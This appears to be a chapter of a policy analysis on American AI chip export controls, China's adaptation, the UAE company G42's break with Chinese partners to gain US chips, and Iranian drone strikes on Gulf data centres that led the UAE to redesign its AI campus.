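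China's main obstacle to making better chips is lithography, the step that prints circuits on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and it has never had permission to send one to China. SMIC makes circuits nearly as fine by using older machines and exposing some layers several times, which is slower and produces more defects. It therefore gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. SMIC wants to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine but had not yet used it to make working chips.

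Chinese companies had replaced some American chip designs with their own, but they still had some of their AI chips made abroad. Until 19 November 2026, some of them could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which is suitable for powerful AI chips, if checks showed that their designs fell outside American controls. The new rule ended that arrangement. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that most Chinese designers can now use only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory, unless they obtain a licence. Samsung, whose Chinese customers include Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance, also suspended some deliveries, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*.

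Domestic supply of AI chips falls well short of demand. By September, Huawei had raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 per cent, blaming a shortage of components. DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training.

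### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek claimed to have spent only $6 million training the model that surprised American officials in January 2025. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, has up to a trillion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them at a time. Such efficiency would be attractive even without chip controls, because it makes AI cheaper to run, but a shortage of chips makes it more urgent. DeepSeek also adapted V4 to Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to prepare for the model.

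Chinese developers also save computing power by following American ones. They can read published research, copy methods that have already worked, and train their models on the answers of stronger models, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow in these ways. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) reports a similar estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of that lead.

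Both estimates suggest that a small gap between models can hide a large shortage of chips. They also mean that Chinese progress depends partly on how well American companies protect their models. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with such measures.

### Turning down American chips

When the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Chinese government mostly declined the chance to relieve its chip shortage. In December 2025 Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered requiring buyers to purchase domestic chips too. In January 2026 customs officers were told to block the H200, according to Jordamøn, although Chinese companies were also hearing that they could prepare orders. By May the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers. They held back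 after guidance from their own government, which reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had to pass through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products to China in the three months to late October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November Nvidia stopped shipping these products to China without explaining why.

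The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about 1.6 times the TPP of all 750,000 chips Huawei hoped to make that year. China was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its domestic suppliers, or perhaps to keep its bargaining position.

Beijing largely kept up its push for domestic chips even when American pressure eased. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners had learned from repeated American reversals that Washington could withdraw any permission it gave. Beijing may also have wanted a protected chip industry all along. In either case, Washington's offer came too late to undo the effects of its earlier restrictions, and the November 2026 rule gave Beijing another reason not to rely on American permission.

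### Minerals and the trade truce

China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and is the largest producer of germanium. It began to restrict exports of both in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths, metals with many uses in electronics and weapons.

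The clearest exchange of concessions came that autumn. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and in October China broadened its rare-earth controls. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, and in November both governments suspended their measures for a year. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) links the American suspension to the trade negotiations, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes the Chinese one. Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is hard to say how much leverage the mineral controls alone gave China.

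The counter-threat did not stop further American controls. BIS issued its rule on rented chips days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but a week later it kept the mineral ban suspended until 27 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing should negotiate with friendlier American officials because new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

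Beijing has kept the means to escalate. It still requires export licences and forbids sales to American military users. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war intensified in 2025, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But each interruption encourages buyers to find another source, which is the same problem Washington faces with chips. When China suspended its export ban in 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* noted that Western governments were funding new refining capacity but that none of it was likely to reach scale within a year.

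### Did the controls speed China up?

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the American controls of October 2022. Its first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the next year its "Made in China 2025" plan called for much greater self-sufficiency in chips and other technologies. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, China's most important chip manufacturing process, also predates the controls. In July 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights reported finding a chip made with it in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. But earlier American measures against Huawei and SMIC had already given both companies reasons to move faster.

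China's third national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, about 69 per cent more than the second, which had been about 47 per cent larger than the first. These figures are consistent with the controls adding urgency to an existing plan, though three funds are a very short trend and only part of China's spending on chips.

Nvidia supplied most of the AI chips used by Chinese cloud companies in late 2024, but by spring 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share had fallen to zero. Nvidia later made limited sales, and in a single quarter they brought in a fifth of what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in the whole year. Huawei's growth is therefore a poor guide to whether Chinese companies would choose its chips if they could buy freely from both suppliers.

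China can replace American chips faster without making faster progress in AI. A developer that replaces an Nvidia chip with a weaker Huawei one depends less on America but has less computing power, which leading Chinese researchers have said they are short of. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that at a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave less than a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives at the conference blamed limited computing capacity and the chip controls.

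The controls cause only part of the shortage. The largest American technology companies planned to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and the main Chinese companies about $102 billion. If computing power were proportional to that spending, America would have between seven and eight times as much as China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the figure at roughly sixteen times. The comparison is crude, because companies also spend on other things and today's chips reflect several years of purchases. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies would have much less computing power than their American rivals even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

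The controls' effect on Chinese models is hard to see. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute compared the models on cybersecurity tasks, so its estimate does not contradict Epoch's broader average.

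Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and said the gap had "effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reported. It relied on a ranking in which people compare two models' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The difference is 2.7 per cent, but percentages mean little on this kind of scale. A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are also too easy to show which model is more capable.

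Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with the next better American model gives a different answer from comparing it with the next worse one, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

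Chinese developers have lagged American ones by around seven months for several years, so they have improved at roughly the same rate. This is impressive given how little computing power they have, but it does not show that the controls accelerated them. Their speed also depends on how fast American companies advance, because Chinese developers partly follow American work.

### Two readings of the evidence

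People who think the controls work point to China's shortage of chips. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones, pay rising prices for Huawei's and still train largely on Nvidia's. If distillation and other ways of following American developers become harder, the shortage should widen the gap between American and Chinese models. In their view, the United States has gained time, though only months, and has to keep closing loopholes to preserve that lead.

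People who think the controls backfired point to the customers that Huawei and SMIC gained when Nvidia was shut out. Large orders from Chinese companies pay for better chips and the software needed to use them. DeepSeek now designs models for Huawei's hardware, which makes it easier for others to switch to it. Even if the controls slowed China's progress somewhat in the 2020s, they may leave it with an industry that Washington can no longer threaten. Beijing shares responsibility for this outcome, because its import restrictions have protected Huawei from competition with Nvidia's H200 since early 2026.

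Huawei would sell more chips under either reading, so its revenue cannot show which is right. The total computing power available to Chinese developers, including what they rent and smuggle, would be better evidence. If the controls sped up China's AI, that total should eventually exceed what Chinese companies could have bought in an open market. The growth of Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools could provide another test. If American pressure drove that growth, companies that compete with restricted foreign tools should have grown faster after 2022 than those that make tools China could still import.

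The November 2026 rule may also help show whether the controls constrain Chinese developers. CNBC has reported that the gap between the leading Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. If it does, and Chinese companies release models later or train smaller ones, there will be stronger evidence that the controls are working. If domestic chips fill the gap in supply and the lag stays near seven months, the controls will look less effective. This test is imperfect because American companies are also making distillation harder.

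### Cutting off supply and threatening to attack

The target of a threatened attack can decide whether to give in before it is harmed. The chip controls are already in force, and when Washington explained their purpose on introducing them, it named nothing China could do to have them lifted. G42, an Emirati AI company, gained access to American chips by giving up Chinese partners, but Washington made China no comparable general offer. Most of the policy is therefore denial rather than coercion, since it is meant to leave China with fewer chips whatever Beijing decides. China's search for substitutes is better evidence of how a country adapts to harm than of whether it would give in to avoid it.

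Governments can also adjust an embargo in small steps. Washington has set limits by chip, buyer, quantity and location. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Being able to adjust an embargo gradually makes bargaining easier than it would be after a missile strike, which nobody can partly reverse. But a government can easily withdraw the relief it grants, so relief gives the target little reason to abandon its substitutes for the embargoed goods.

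An embargo mostly leaves existing facilities intact. When BIS acted against Chinese subsidiaries abroad in 2026, it neither required data centres to stop using their chips nor cut off servicing. But under the later rule on renting computing power, a foreign data centre may need permission to use chips it already has if it starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Controls can also weaken a working factory over time. In 2025 Washington withdrew exemptions that had let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send American equipment freely to their plants in China. It said it would license the companies to keep operating the plants but not to expand or upgrade them. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) quotes an analyst who expected the plants to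 become steadily less competitive.

China has had four years to adapt to American chip controls while its data centres kept running. The controls give it little reason to bury those data centres, or to move them inland as it moved factories in the 1960s for fear of attack. A country facing missile strikes could not count on having as much time, and it would have to protect the chips it already owned as well as find new ones.

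## An Emirati AI company gives up Chinese partners for American chips

Washington made G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, choose between giving up its Chinese partners and risking the loss of American technology. By contrast, it never told China what it could do to have the chip controls lifted. G42 gave up its Chinese partners, and by July 2026 it could buy the best American AI chips without a licence, though the permission was due to expire after nine months.

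### Pressure came before the money

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, so a threat to the company was almost a threat to the state. G42 had built some of its infrastructure with Huawei and worked with other Chinese companies. The Decoder cited reports that American intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass advanced technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. According to the trade publication AJOT, G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government.

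Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 reached an understanding in 2023 with BIS, the agency that runs the American chip controls, that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. That November, the New York Times described the company's Chinese ties, and within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting off Chinese suppliers, according to Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*.

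The public threat came later, in January 2024. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) to ask the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on its trade blacklist. American companies need government permission to supply a blacklisted firm, and SpaceWar reported that Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI had commercial ties with G42 or its subsidiaries.

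Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 that April, after the threat, although officials may have hinted at rewards during the private talks. The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China* says the demand was that G42 end any cooperation with China. G42 had to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its systems, according to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft's G42 AI Deal 'Positive' As It Ousted Huawei*. It also gave up Chinese investments. The cryptocurrency news site CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* says these included a stake in ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

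G42 might have moved towards American suppliers anyway. The Decoder reported in 2023 that G42 had approached the American chip companies Nvidia and Cerebras as it moved away from Chinese hardware. It was already using Cerebras chips in the Condor Galaxy supercomputer. But G42 was negotiating with BIS in the same year, so the purchases may have been part of its response to American pressure. The threat probably explains the sale of Chinese investments better than it explains the choice of chips, because G42 could have bought from Nvidia and kept its shares in Chinese companies.

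### A slow reward

Microsoft and G42 formalized their promises to Washington in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed with the US and UAE governments. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft commits $15.2B to accelerate UAE’s AI future* says the agreement set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

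Washington did not publicly commit to a number of chips or a delivery date. It first let Microsoft send advanced chips to a Microsoft facility in the UAE. At that point, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*, G42 was still trying to convince American authorities that they could trust it. In an account of its UAE investments, Microsoft later said it had received its licences largely because of its work to meet the US government's security requirements.

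The UAE offered the United States investment as well as a break with China. In March 2025 it signed a $1.4 trillion investment framework with the United States, in the same week that Sheikh Tahnoon visited the Oval Office. G42 had set up an American subsidiary two months earlier (The National, 2025). When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres there. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced technology in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

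The American press widely reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year under an agreement with the US, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, calls the agreement preliminary and puts G42's share at 100,000 chips a year.

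The first licences of Trump's second term again went to Microsoft. The Commerce Department approved them in September 2025 under "stringent" safeguards, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) reported that they covered computing power equal to about 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. G42 had to wait until November, about two years after it announced its break with Chinese suppliers, for permission to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That licence covered only a little over a third of G42's reported annual share.

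G42 has also expanded in the United States. Its cloud company, Core42, increased its capacity at a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts in 2026, according to The National (2026). The expansion gives G42 a place in the American market but also puts more of its equipment where American courts and regulators can reach it.

### The July 2026 rules

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face tighter controls because of concerns about missile technology and chemical and biological weapons. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members receive some of the most generous exemptions from American export licensing. The other members are NATO countries and other allies, and the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*.

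After the change, American suppliers still need a licence to export chips to the UAE unless the recipient is a UAE government agency or a company that BIS has approved by name. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) warns that press reports often missed this requirement. BIS approved G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

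BIS gave reasons for the new rules other than the UAE's break with China. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) credits the UAE with helping the United States against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes that began in February. It also praises Emirati export controls and values the country's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS added that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Breaking with China was probably necessary for this treatment, but there is little reason to think it would have been enough on its own.

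### A new demand

G42 and Core42's approval lasts only 270 days and expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep it. In *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026), export control experts said they had never seen such a condition and did not know how the companies could meet it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or the US government might expect an American company to buy a majority of the shares.

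In September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. TNW had not independently verified the talks.

TNW argues that each of G42's concessions has secured only temporary permission. That gives later targets reason to fear that conceding will invite further demands. In the earlier notation, a deadline like this raises q, the chance of harm despite compliance.

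Washington may not intend the deadline as a threat. EnterpriseAM suggests that officials may have wanted to be able to withdraw access if American technology reached China, or to have something to trade for Emirati investment. The Trump administration may also want a stake in G42, as it has taken stakes in other strategically important companies such as Intel.

American ownership would harm G42's business much more than removing Huawei equipment did. The company sells "sovereign AI", meaning that governments in the Middle East and Africa can use its data centres while keeping legal and political control over their work. American law lets police with a warrant obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch.

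### Checking that G42 had left China

Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, but it also owns part of G42 and sells services in the UAE, so it would lose money if an audit ended the relationship. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country who works with the Emirati authorities against smuggling. Such an officer can find hidden shipments more easily than a Chinese customer using chips over the internet.

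G42 agreed to address remote access in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the company would build a shared monitoring system. The system was meant to let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE to break export rules. Helberg called it "unprecedented". Asked about G42's Chinese ties, he said that to the best of his knowledge, after thorough due diligence, the company had cut them.

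Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 owns the framework behind this system and could shape the standards to suit its future chip purchases. Neither side has published the details needed to judge whether that matters, such as whether American officials can see the raw records of who uses the chips or only what G42 chooses to report.

The House China committee had raised similar doubts in 2024. It acknowledged Microsoft's promise to wind down G42's Chinese investments but warned that "the devil is in the details". That July, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats cite this as evidence that G42 had tried to obscure its ties to Beijing. The transfer took the investments off G42's books, which may have been all Washington had asked for, but an Abu Dhabi firm still held them.

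The Democrats' report also cites an October 2025 Financial Times article reporting that American intelligence officials had found that G42 supplied technology China used to improve its missiles. The Democrats' report doesn't date the transfer. If it happened before the 2023 understanding, it helps explain why Washington pressured G42, but if it happened afterward, G42 broke its promise.

Critics have also questioned why Washington approved the chips. According to the same report, an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the commerce secretary to testify about the July 2026 rules. Helberg denied that the investment had bought access to chips, saying that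 the United States wants to export them anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. But if the investment influenced the decision, the approvals are weaker evidence that Washington was satisfied with G42's break from China.

There is little public evidence of what other technology links the UAE kept with China. Reuters reported that the bargain covered AI, which would leave the UAE free to trade with China and invest there in other industries. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that some critics also feared the UAE could rent its new computing power to Beijing. The November 2026 restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies should make this harder, if suppliers and officials can identify the real customer.

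### Why cooperation was cheap for the UAE

The earlier condition for compliance, (p − q) × H > V, leaves out rewards. Let B be the value of what the target receives only if it complies. It then does better by complying when

(p − q) × H + B > V.

G42's decision is weak evidence about the power of threats, because a large enough reward could have produced the same result. If American investment and chips were worth more to the UAE than G42's Chinese partnerships, the UAE would have gained by switching even if Washington had threatened nothing.

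The UAE could also comply without giving up its AI programme. It replaced Chinese suppliers with American ones that made better chips, and it gained a far larger campus than it could have equipped with chips from China, whose own developers were short of them. Closer ties with Washington had military value too. The two countries set up a joint military task force on AI in July 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

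American companies wanted the programme to succeed. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the campus's first phase, a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, according to EnterpriseAM. Emirati investors also own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Cutting off the chips would therefore hurt American businesses, which makes Washington's promises somewhat more believable and gives the UAE some bargaining power. Brookings warns that this power could grow, because the United States would find it expensive to move AI infrastructure out of a host country during a dispute.

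Under MAIM, a rival such as China would face a very different demand, because it would have to limit the AI programme itself, and no other supplier could replace what it gave up. If it valued the programme at 100 and the rewards at 30, the threat would have to make up the remaining 70. The rewards would also be less credible, since American companies would be helping a competitor and American officials would worry about strengthening an enemy. Even the UAE, a military partner with large investments in the United States, has chip access for its leading AI company only until April 2027.

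## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres and the redesign of the UAE's AI campus

The UAE got its American chips by tying its AI industry to American companies, and those ties became dangerous when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Iran later named G42 as a possible target and published a map of the campus G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. The UAE is reportedly redesigning most of the campus, but it has not abandoned the project or loosened its ties with Washington.

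### From drone strikes to a demand

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power from groups of data centres that it calls regions. The first strike on its UAE region came on the afternoon of 1 March. AWS (2026) initially told customers about a "localized power issue", then about "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire. By the next day it was describing drone strikes. Drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE, and a drone that came down near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it.

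Iran's attacks were the first deliberate wartime attacks on private companies' data centres, according to The Intercept. Iranian state television said they were meant to highlight the data centres' role "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". It is unclear whether the buildings hosted any military work, or whether losing them hindered any army. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington, accusing it of making investment in Gulf data centres a loyalty test and then using the centres for military purposes.

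Iran's threats soon widened. On 11 March, a news outlet linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) listed 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, by the American think tank CSIS. The targets belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The same day, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran that held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army.

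In late March the IRGC published another list, this time of 18 companies, including G42. A few days after warning American companies, the IRGC claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Kanchwala's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE* reports that the IRGC said it hit Bahrain because of Amazon's ties to American military operations. Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai, but this remains unconfirmed, and all the damage EnterpriseAM described in October was at Amazon's sites.

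In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not publicly known, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. The UAE could therefore no longer count on secrecy to protect the first phase.

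The fighting eased after April, but the threats resumed in October. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, warned that further American attacks could endanger data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables. According to Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ*, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, made a similar threat but said Tehran had not yet chosen particular data centres or cables as targets.

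Later that month the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that work with AI companies Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. He told governments, funds and companies in the region to give such firms "No finance, equity, land, and energy". His demand was much closer to compellence than the March strikes had been, because it specified what Iran wanted the Gulf states to stop doing. He also threatened "enforcement", which could mean more strikes, but Iran had not shown that the authority existed in practice.

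### What Amazon lost and what it could move

Each AWS region has several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep customers' services running. The UAE region has three zones, and the March strikes disabled two of them.

AWS reported trouble in one zone about 17 hours before it reported any in a second, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous. In between, Amazon's main storage service, S3, kept working normally, as designed. After the second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably save or retrieve their files, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region.

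Cloud companies design these systems mainly for accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of at least two failing that year would be about 3 in 10,000. In a war the failures are related, because an attacker who has hit one zone may then hit another.

The drones caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. At the first site, the fire department shut down the generators as well as the main supply while it fought the fire. A small strike can therefore cause a data centre to lose all power for hours, even if it has backup generators.

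Amazon's engineers tried to restore services with software while others repaired the buildings. By 3 March they had changed S3 so that customers could retrieve newly saved files, but many older files remained unavailable until the damaged sites were running again. AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time as the extent of the damage became clear.

| Date of notice | UAE | Bahrain |
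|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One zone down, with recovery "multiple hours away" | No damage reported yet |
| 2 March | Two zones down, with recovery expected to take at least a day | One zone down, with recovery expected to take at least a day |
| 30 April | Region cannot run customers' applications reliably; repairs expected to take several months | Whole region unavailable; repairs expected to take several months |
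| 15 September | Data held only in one zone is beyond recovery; work continues on the other two | Data held only in Bahrain is beyond recovery; next update due in early 2027 |

In mid-November, the AWS dashboard still listed both regions as disrupted and had no newer announcement about either.

AWS told customers on 2 March to back up their data and consider moving their work out of the Middle East. By the next day it strongly recommended moving and suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most customers in Bahrain moved in the few weeks between the first attack and the failure of a second zone there in April, which took down the whole region.

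MongoDB, a database company that runs its service partly on Amazon's servers, told users in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not move or restore work in Bahrain, and that there was no way to recover data that existed only there. The outages also affected some banking operations, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

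Spreading a service across zones in one small country protected it against a single strike but not against a series of strikes. Copies that customers had already made in another country survived. Amazon could offer its customers capacity elsewhere because it runs data centres around the world. According to CRN's *AWS Data Center 'Disrupted' By Drones In Middle East*, it was looking to invest $200 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. A developer with a single large cluster would find it much harder to replace lost capacity.

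### From one campus to many sites

The UAE originally planned to put the five-gigawatt project on a single site of 26 square kilometres. On 11 September Reuters reported, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that the project would probably become a network of sites across the country. Reuters cited six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and four of the six described the change to a network.

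The sources said officials were considering putting some data centres underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but there are mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Three sources said the new design included interceptors against drones and missiles, as well as electronic jamming. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

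The redesign combines dispersal with hardening. If the UAE split the five gigawatts equally among ten sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But the UAE would have to defend all ten, and dispersal would help less if the sites shared a power supply or network connections.

The redesign comes too late for Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, which has been under construction since 2025. Two sources expected work to continue at the original site with some added protection from air attack. If so, a fifth of the planned capacity would remain in one place, near a military base and on Iran's map. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, also points out that spreading out future data centres does not move those already built.

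There is fairly good evidence that the attacks prompted the redesign. According to the sources, Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbours, and were considering defences against the kinds of weapons Iran had used. But the UAE seems to be protecting valuable infrastructure in general, and AI is one of the more expensive examples. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai may also put parts of its new main airport underground.

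G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was "progressing as planned", although its details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This fits the sources' account if G42 was referring mainly to the first phase. OpenAI also said it was making good progress. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. In late October EnterpriseAM still described the plan as unfinished.

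The redesign shows what officials were considering after an attack, but nobody can yet measure how well it works. The UAE might announce a network of sites and then build most of it close to the original one, because moving power lines and cooling systems is expensive. Or it might bury only a few government facilities. Either choice would leave most of the country's AI capacity about as exposed as before.

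### Building continues, with more caution

EnterpriseAM reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued despite occasional fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be ready by the end of the year. In Saudi Arabia, Microsoft planned to open a cloud region in November, and Amazon planned to provide up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first AI zone by 2028.

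Continued construction is only weak evidence that the companies felt safe, because a company that has already paid for land, chips and half a building may finish building even if it would not start the project now. New commitments are better evidence. In September, six months after drones hit a competitor's data centres, Microsoft announced that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Only $2 billion of that was new, but this is still a large sum to promise so soon after the attack.

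Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia either declined to comment to EnterpriseAM on their plans or did not reply. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the Middle East, said several international developers had told him their boards were more cautious about investing further. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had opposed American data centres in the Gulf before the war, thought many companies were waiting to see what happened.

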